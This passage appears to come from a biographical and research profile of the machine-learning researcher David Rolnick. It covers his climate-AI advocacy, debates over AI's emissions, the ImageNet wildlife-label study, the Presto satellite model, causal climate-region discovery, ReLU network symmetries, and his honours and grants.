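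Rolnick and six others also wrote *Climate Change and Artificial Intelligence: Recommendations for Government Action*, which is listed in the notes to Resources Radio's *Using artificial intelligence to tackle climate change with Priya Donti*. Climate Change AI worked on the report with the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, to show governments how to remove the obstacles that slow work on AI for climate change. It released the report on 8 November 2021, during the COP26 conference in Glasgow.

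Much of the data and expertise is in rich countries, and the AI Climate Institute is meant to help developing countries design their own AI tools for climate action. Climate Change AI and the Brazilian institute ITS Rio ran a five-day pilot for it in Belém in October 2025 (Climate Change AI's *AI Climate Institute Workshop* describes the plan). In 2026 Climate Change AI held its summer school online again and put the lectures and tutorials on the web. The *Summer School 2026 Resource Repository* also links to pages for COP31, held in Antalya in November, and for a workshop at NeurIPS 2026.

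### Rolnick on hype

Since the 2019 paper, Rolnick has warned against expecting too much of AI, but his emphasis has shifted. In the interview with Thomas in April 2020, he said people tend to believe either that AI will solve all their problems or that it is all hype, and that the truth lies in between. He was optimistic about the tools themselves, telling investors that the science and technology were "already there" and that the risk lay in particular businesses. That is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper's *Uncertain Impact* flags, although he added that he meant many cases, not all.

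Rolnick (2023), in *AI-for-climate*, argued that powerful machine learning methods often fall short on climate problems. Researchers develop them on benchmarks, or standard test problems, which can leave out constraints that matter in practice. A general-purpose method may also ignore helpful task-specific information. In September 2025 he told Branswell (2025), in *AI for good*, that people often jump at "flashy tools" without thinking about what will be useful to them. He said part of Climate Change AI's mission was to build the field on something other than hype and "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology can solve the world's problems.

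Two months later he was on the programme at COP30 in Belém. The UNFCCC, the UN's climate body, listed him for a short talk in a session on helping countries use AI for the climate, and Climate Change AI listed him for a panel on the energy transition.

### AI's own emissions

In 2021 Rolnick told MIT Technology Review that he was "much more worried about negative applications" of machine learning than about its energy use. He acknowledged that training the largest models took a lot of energy, but said it accounted for a tiny fraction of global emissions. The article gave oil and gas exploration as an example of a riskier application. Rolnick made these comments more than a year before the release of ChatGPT and the data-centre boom that followed.

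Kaack, Donti and colleagues, including Rolnick, turned this distinction into a framework in *Aligning artificial intelligence with climate change mitigation* (2022). A slide shown at ICLR divides AI's effects on the climate into four kinds:

- Computing and hardware: emissions from running the computers and from manufacturing them.
- Uses that help climate action, such as forecasting for grids.
- Uses that increase emissions, such as finding and extracting oil.
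- System-level effects: wider changes in what people do and how the economy develops. If self-driving cars lead people to travel more, the extra traffic belongs here.

Computing is the easiest of these to measure because data centres have electricity meters. Measuring the other effects requires estimating what would have happened without AI. This may help explain why public debate concentrates on data centres, but it doesn't show that they do the most damage. In a talk covered by AIhub's *ICLR2024 invited talk Priya Donti on why your work matters for climate* (2024), Donti proposed ways for AI researchers and their employers to act on all of these effects, including internal carbon prices and open reporting of impacts.

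AI's energy use has grown since the 2021 comparison. AI and data centres together cause about 0.5% of global carbon dioxide emissions, according to MIT Sloan's *Can AI’s climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, published in August 2026. By 2030, data centres could use three times as much electricity as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria combined, which together have more than 650 million people. Technology companies are also building fossil fuel plants to supply data centres. Atkin (2026), in *AI’s climate problem is worse than we thought*, reported that Microsoft had made a deal with Chevron for a large gas plant in Texas, and that Amazon was planning the biggest fossil fuel power plant in US history. The word "tiny" is therefore harder to defend than it was in 2021, though the 0.5% figure covers all data centres, and Rolnick was speaking only of training large models.

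A 2026 study in the journal *npj Climate Action* estimated the other side of the comparison. It modelled what happens if AI makes both fossil fuels and renewable energy more productive, and found that global emissions rise by as much as 1.8 billion tonnes a year. Co-authors Holly Alpine and Maksym Chepeliev, an economist at Purdue University, discussed the study with Roberts (2026) in *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Half a percent of that is about 0.2 billion tonnes, and the study's upper figure is roughly nine times as large. If the study is even close to right, Rolnick ranked the two effects correctly in 2021.

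But the figure comes from an economic model, and nobody has measured these emissions directly. The result depends heavily on the size of the fossil fuel industry, where even a small gain in productivity means a lot of extra fuel. Roberts asked whether the model underestimates how much AI helps renewables, and whether other companies would step in if Microsoft stopped selling AI to oil producers. The second objection affects how much Microsoft could achieve by stopping, but not the estimate for AI as a whole. Alpine, who resigned from Microsoft in 2024 over its oil and gas contracts to start a campaign on the issue, isn't neutral.

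System-level effects could be larger than those of AI's energy use or harmful applications. John Sterman of MIT and Jennifer Turliuk argue that if AI makes the economy grow even modestly faster, the added activity could raise projected warming far more than AI's own emissions do. Rolnick's 2021 remark compared only energy use and harmful applications, but the framework he helped write a year later also covers system-level effects.

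A pledge at COP31 called for countries to support AI and make sure that its power supply is sustainable, according to The Irish Times' *AI arrives at Cop31 as both climate ally and climate problem* (2026). Clean power would reduce the emissions from computing but not the amount of oil and gas that AI helps companies extract, since a solar-powered data centre can do that work just as well.

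## McGill and Mila: appointment, research and honours

Rolnick joined McGill's School of Computer Science and Mila in 2020, according to McGill Reporter's *Paul Masset and David Rolnick awarded 2025 Alfred P. Sloan Research Fellowships*. In October 2026, Mila's profile still listed him as an assistant professor, and also as an adjunct professor of computer science and operations research at the Université de Montréal.

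Mila grew out of a laboratory that Yoshua Bengio founded at the Université de Montréal in 1993. Since 2017 it has been a partnership between that university and McGill, and by 2022 it had about 1,000 students and researchers. Its core academic members are professors at the partner universities. According to Mila's *Demandes de supervision*, every student at Mila works under an affiliated professor, so much of a core member's job is running a research group.

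In January 2021 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) made Rolnick a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. CIFAR awards the chairs together with Mila and Canada's two other national AI institutes, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Davidson (2021), in *Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program surges past 100*, wrote that Rolnick was one of 29 new chairs that month and that the programme aimed to attract outstanding researchers to Canada with long-term funding. CIFAR announced the renewal of his chair in October 2025. Brooks (2025), in *Advancing AI research in Canada*, reported that each chair brings five years of research money. Liam Paull, another Mila professor, told Brooks that the money is unrestricted, and Rolnick said it had supported students in "high-risk harder-to-fund areas". Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*,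 reported $24 million for 42 new and renewed chairs, an average of about $570,000 each.

### Mislabelled animals

The chairs programme helped fund a study of ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to compare image-recognition models. Wild animals make up 27% of it, but its makers consulted no wildlife experts. They found pictures through Google Image Search and had members of the public check them.

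For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Luccioni and Rolnick hired 20 experts, all with at least graduate-level training in the relevant animals, to review the validation set, which researchers use for testing. It has 50 pictures for each of 269 kinds of wild animal, 13,450 in all. When several experts reviewed the same pictures, they worked independently and the majority decided the label, with the existing label kept if they tied. The work cost nearly $10,000, at roughly $50 an hour.

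The experts judged 12.3% of the pictures to be in the wrong class. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 classes at least half of the pictures were wrong. Many of the mistakes come from names. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means any young fox, and 92% of the pictures in that class are wrong because they show the young of other species. Over half of the pictures labelled "leaf beetle" show something else, mostly other beetles sitting on leaves. The black-footed ferret is endangered and nocturnal, but nearly every picture in its class shows a pet ferret indoors.

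About 12% of ImageNet's wildlife classes overlap with others. Mongooses and meerkats, for example, have separate classes, although a meerkat is a mongoose. The choice of animals also favours the United States. Of the 25 classes that name a single bird species, 60% are species found there, compared with 8.4% of all bird species worldwide. Although there are 49 species of jay, 62% of the jay pictures show the blue jay.

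The wrongly labelled animals make up about 3.3% of the validation set's 50,000 pictures. A model that identified every animal correctly would be marked wrong on those pictures, and Luccioni and Rolnick note that researchers claim new records by tiny margins. Rolnick's 2017 experiments showed that networks can learn from training data full of random label errors, but the ImageNet errors are systematic (herons and egrets labelled as cranes, for example) and affect the test itself. Relabelling wouldn't fix the collection, because many of the animals belong to no ImageNet class.

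### Satellite data, one pixel at a time

Labels are also a problem in mapping crops or forests from space, because there are too few of them. In one of the group's test cases, crop mapping in Brazil, only 203 labelled examples were available for training. Satellites do produce huge amounts of unlabelled data, and *Lightweight, Pre-trained Transformers for Remote Sensing Timeseries* (2023) describes a model, Presto, that learns from this data first.

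Most earlier models of this kind treated satellite data as pictures taken at a single moment. Presto instead uses twelve months of data from a single pixel, a square of ground 10 metres across. The input includes colours, infrared, radar, weather and a land-cover class for each month, along with the pixel's location and terrain. The researchers collected 21.5 million such records from around the world, hid part of each one and trained the model to fill in the gap. Sometimes they hid a run of months, and sometimes everything from one group of measurements, so that the model would learn to handle the gaps left by clouds and missing sensors.

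After this training, the researchers throw away the part of the model that fills in gaps. The part that remains turns any pixel's history into 128 numbers, and a simple regression on those numbers can learn to recognise a crop from a few hundred labels. It has 129 weights to fit, one for each number and a constant. They tested this on crop mapping in Kenya, Brazil and Togo. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model misses crops and when it marks crops that aren't there:

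| Model | Weights in total | Weights fitted to the task | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a standard method built from decision trees) | – | – | 0.44 |
| MOSAIKS-1D (an image method that the researchers adapted to time series) | 418,000 | 8,193 | 0.74 |
| TIML (an earlier crop-mapping model) | 91,000 | 91,000 | 0.80 |
| Presto with a regression | 402,000 | 129 | 0.84 |

Presto is tiny by current standards. Some image-based models for satellite data have over 300 million weights, and size matters when a map requires billions of predictions. The researchers could adapt Presto on a single processor, while other methods need a cluster. More surprisingly, it was competitive on some tasks with single images and no time series, where they summarised its output over all the pixels. They explain this by noting that many satellite tasks depend little on a pixel's wider surroundings. That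 wouldn't hold for a task that depends on shape, such as telling a road from a car park.

### Finding regions and the links between them

Climate scientists want to know how large patterns such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, affect weather far away. They have measurements at thousands of points on a grid, and need to group the points into meaningful regions and then find out which regions influence which. Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2026) do both at once in *Learning a Spatial Partitioning and its Causal Relations from Temporal Data*. Rolnick is the last of the nine authors.

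This is difficult because many different groupings fit the data equally well. Suppose the pressure is a in one region and b in another. A model could instead use a + b and a − b, which determine the same measurements. But neither corresponds to a place, and asking what a + b causes is not much use to a climate scientist.

*Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, removes this freedom by assuming that each grid point can depend on only one hidden variable. This rules out the sum and difference, because a point in the first region would need both to recover *a*.

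The method enforces this with a table of weights W that has a row for each grid point and a column for each hidden variable. No weight may be negative, and any two different columns j and k must be orthogonal:

$$\sum_i W_{ij}W_{ik} = 0.$$

A sum of nonnegative terms is zero only if every term is zero. So no grid point can have a positive weight in two columns, and the columns divide the map into separate regions. While the method adjusts these weights, it also learns which regions' past values help predict each region's present value, and it penalises every such link so that only useful ones remain. An older method, Varimax-PCMCI, finds the regions first and the links afterwards.

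Brouillard and colleagues proved that a model that exactly fits the true distribution recovers the right hidden variables, apart from their order and scale. They confirmed the theory on simulated data. On real measurements of sea-level pressure, the method produced coherent regions and plausible long-distance links, but the links are hard to verify because the true ones are unknown. The basic model also assumes that one region never affects another within the same time step. It further assumes that the links stay the same over the years, which is awkward for a changing climate.

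Another group, Wang and colleagues (2025), addressed the same problem in *Discovering Latent Causal Graphs from Spatiotemporal Data*. Their method, SPACY, avoids assumptions about effects within a time step and also identified known phenomena in real climate data.

### Hidden symmetries

Rolnick has also continued his theoretical work. His 2019 method reconstructs a ReLU network from its outputs, except for the order of the neurons in a layer and the scale of each neuron's weights, which no method can recover. In *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick asked when the weights can be changed without changing the network's function, beyond reordering neurons and rescaling weights. They call these additional changes hidden symmetries.

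A simple case is a neuron in the second hidden layer whose weights and bias are all negative. The first layer's outputs are never below zero, so this neuron's input is always negative and ReLU always turns it into zero. Small changes to the neuron's weights therefore don't affect the network's output, so querying the network can't reveal them.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, at least some choices of weights have no hidden symmetries. To estimate how common such choices are, they also ran experiments on networks with random weights. The chance of having no hidden symmetries fell towards zero as they added layers, and rose towards one as they widened the layers and the input. The weights of a deep, narrow network may therefore be impossible to recover in full, though a thief could copy what the network does without them. Researchers were still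 studying the question in 2026, in papers such as *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* and *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*.

### The case for application-driven research

Presto and the ImageNet study both suggest that standard benchmarks are a poor guide to what works in practice. In *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) extended this argument to the whole field. They describe most machine learning research as methods-driven, meaning that researchers design an algorithm to be as general as possible and judge it by its accuracy on a few well-known datasets. Application-driven research starts from a real problem, which determines the data, the design and the measure of success.

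Applications of the same task can have quite different requirements. Labelling land cover in satellite images and identifying animals in photographs are both image classification. The first must use little computation, because the algorithm has to run over whole countries. The second often needs a reliable estimate of its own uncertainty, because ecologists feed the results into statistical models. A single accuracy score doesn't measure either of these. Researchers also usually pick test points at random from the same area as the training points, which can make a model look more accurate than it would be in a new region.

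Rolnick and colleagues say that on many satellite problems a simple random forest outperforms well-known image models. They also argue that work on applications advances machine learning itself. They cite the Fourier Neural Operator, which its inventors built to solve the equations of fluid flow. Others have since used it to increase the resolution of climate data and predict the properties of materials.

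They think the field discourages such work in reviewing, hiring and teaching. Reviewers ask for results on familiar benchmarks even when these have nothing to do with the problem, call subjects as large as agriculture niche, and mistake simple solutions for trivial ones. Hiring committees count papers, and someone who spends a year assembling a dataset with a local community will have fewer. Students work with ready-made datasets and leaderboards, so they rarely practise turning a messy problem into one that a machine can learn. They say conferences should find reviewers who know the application, employers should pay for data engineers, and students should take at least one project from framing the problem to putting the solution to use.

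The 2024 paper relies on examples and its authors' experience, and doesn't compare acceptance rates for the two kinds of work. The Fourier Neural Operator, an example chosen after it had succeeded, shows that a method can spread from one application to others, but not how often this happens. The complaint about benchmarks is better supported, partly by Rolnick's own results. Rolnick and his colleagues don't want to replace methods-driven research, so a defender of general methods could accept most of their proposals.

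They also acknowledge that they do not address who chooses the applications or who decides what counts as a solution. An algorithm for finding oil is application-driven too, and Rolnick has said that harmful uses worry him more than AI's energy consumption. *Position: We Need Responsible, Application-Driven (RAD) AI Research* (2025) cites the 2024 paper and extends its argument more than it rebuts it, calling for research that is responsible as well as application-driven.

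### Honours

CIFAR named Rolnick one of four AI researchers to watch in 2021, as McGill Reporter's *Four McGill researchers awarded prestigious AI chairs* noted. Later that year MIT Technology Review put him on its list of 35 innovators under 35, mainly for the 2019 climate paper and for organising people around it. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the magazine that Rolnick had been "hugely influential in convening AI practitioners to work on climate change". Ng co-wrote the 2019 paper, so his view is not independent, and he praised Rolnick for building a community more than for any particular result.

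In 2024 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, gave Rolnick an AI2050 Early Career Fellowship for planned research. Climate and weather forecasts based on physics often give a single value for a large area, which is of limited use to a town assessing its own flood risk. According to Rolnick's AI2050 profile, the project is to build tools that predict fine detail from such coarse data. The need is greatest in the Global South, where there are fewer good sensors.

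Rolnick received a Sloan Research Fellowship in 2025. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation awards it to early-career researchers nominated by their colleagues, based on their research, creativity and potential to lead. That year's 126 fellows each received $75,000 over two years. Rolnick thanked the foundation for recognising "cross-disciplinary, application-driven AI" and complained that AI attracts attention for grandiose predictions instead of tools that help people now.

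McGill Reporter also credited the 2021 recommendations to governments, which Rolnick co-led, with helping to shape the EU AI Act. The article didn't specify which parts of the law, and because the university was announcing its own professor's prize, it is not the best source for this claim.

### Sustainability in the Digital Age and the biodiversity centre

Rolnick is scientific co-director of Sustainability in the Digital Age, a think tank at Concordia University in Montreal. He also co-leads the Global Center on AI and Biodiversity Change (ABC), which studies how climate change affects plants and animals.

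Ohio State University leads the centre as a whole, with the University of Pittsburgh and MIT as its American partners. The Canadian members are McGill, the University of British Columbia and the University of Guelph. McGill Reporter's *$3.75 M for new Global Climate Center on AI and Biodiversity Change* names Rolnick and the biologist Laura Pollock as the principal investigators at McGill. NSERC's *AI and Biodiversity Change (ABC)* lists Rolnick as leader of the Canadian project. The US National Science Foundation awarded US$5 million in September 2023, and NSERC, its Canadian counterpart for science and engineering, awarded C$3.75 million. The University of Guelph (2023) put the total at about C$10.5 million.

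One of its projects concerns species that are moving north as the climate warms. Ohio State University's *Ohio State leads new global climate center on AI for biodiversity change* (2023) describes a plan to follow 222 species of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles that breed within 800 kilometres of the US-Canada border. Researchers combine satellite images of habitat with sound recorders, camera traps, DNA samples and photographs from the public to predict which species will cross and when. Rare species are the hardest to model because there are only a few pictures to learn from. Models trained in one place also often do badly in another.

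The American grant runs until 30 September 2028, according to HigherGov, a database of US government awards. The centre has since held a meeting of all its members in Montreal, where Anna Viklund, a research engineer in Rolnick's group, talked about designing software for users as different as ecologists and computer scientists (ABC Global Center, *ABC Wraps All-Hands Meeting with Hands-On Solutions in Montreal*). The centre was still active after October 2025, when ABC Global Center reported that a collaborator at Pittsburgh would share in a US$2 million award to monitor Latin American birds by sound.
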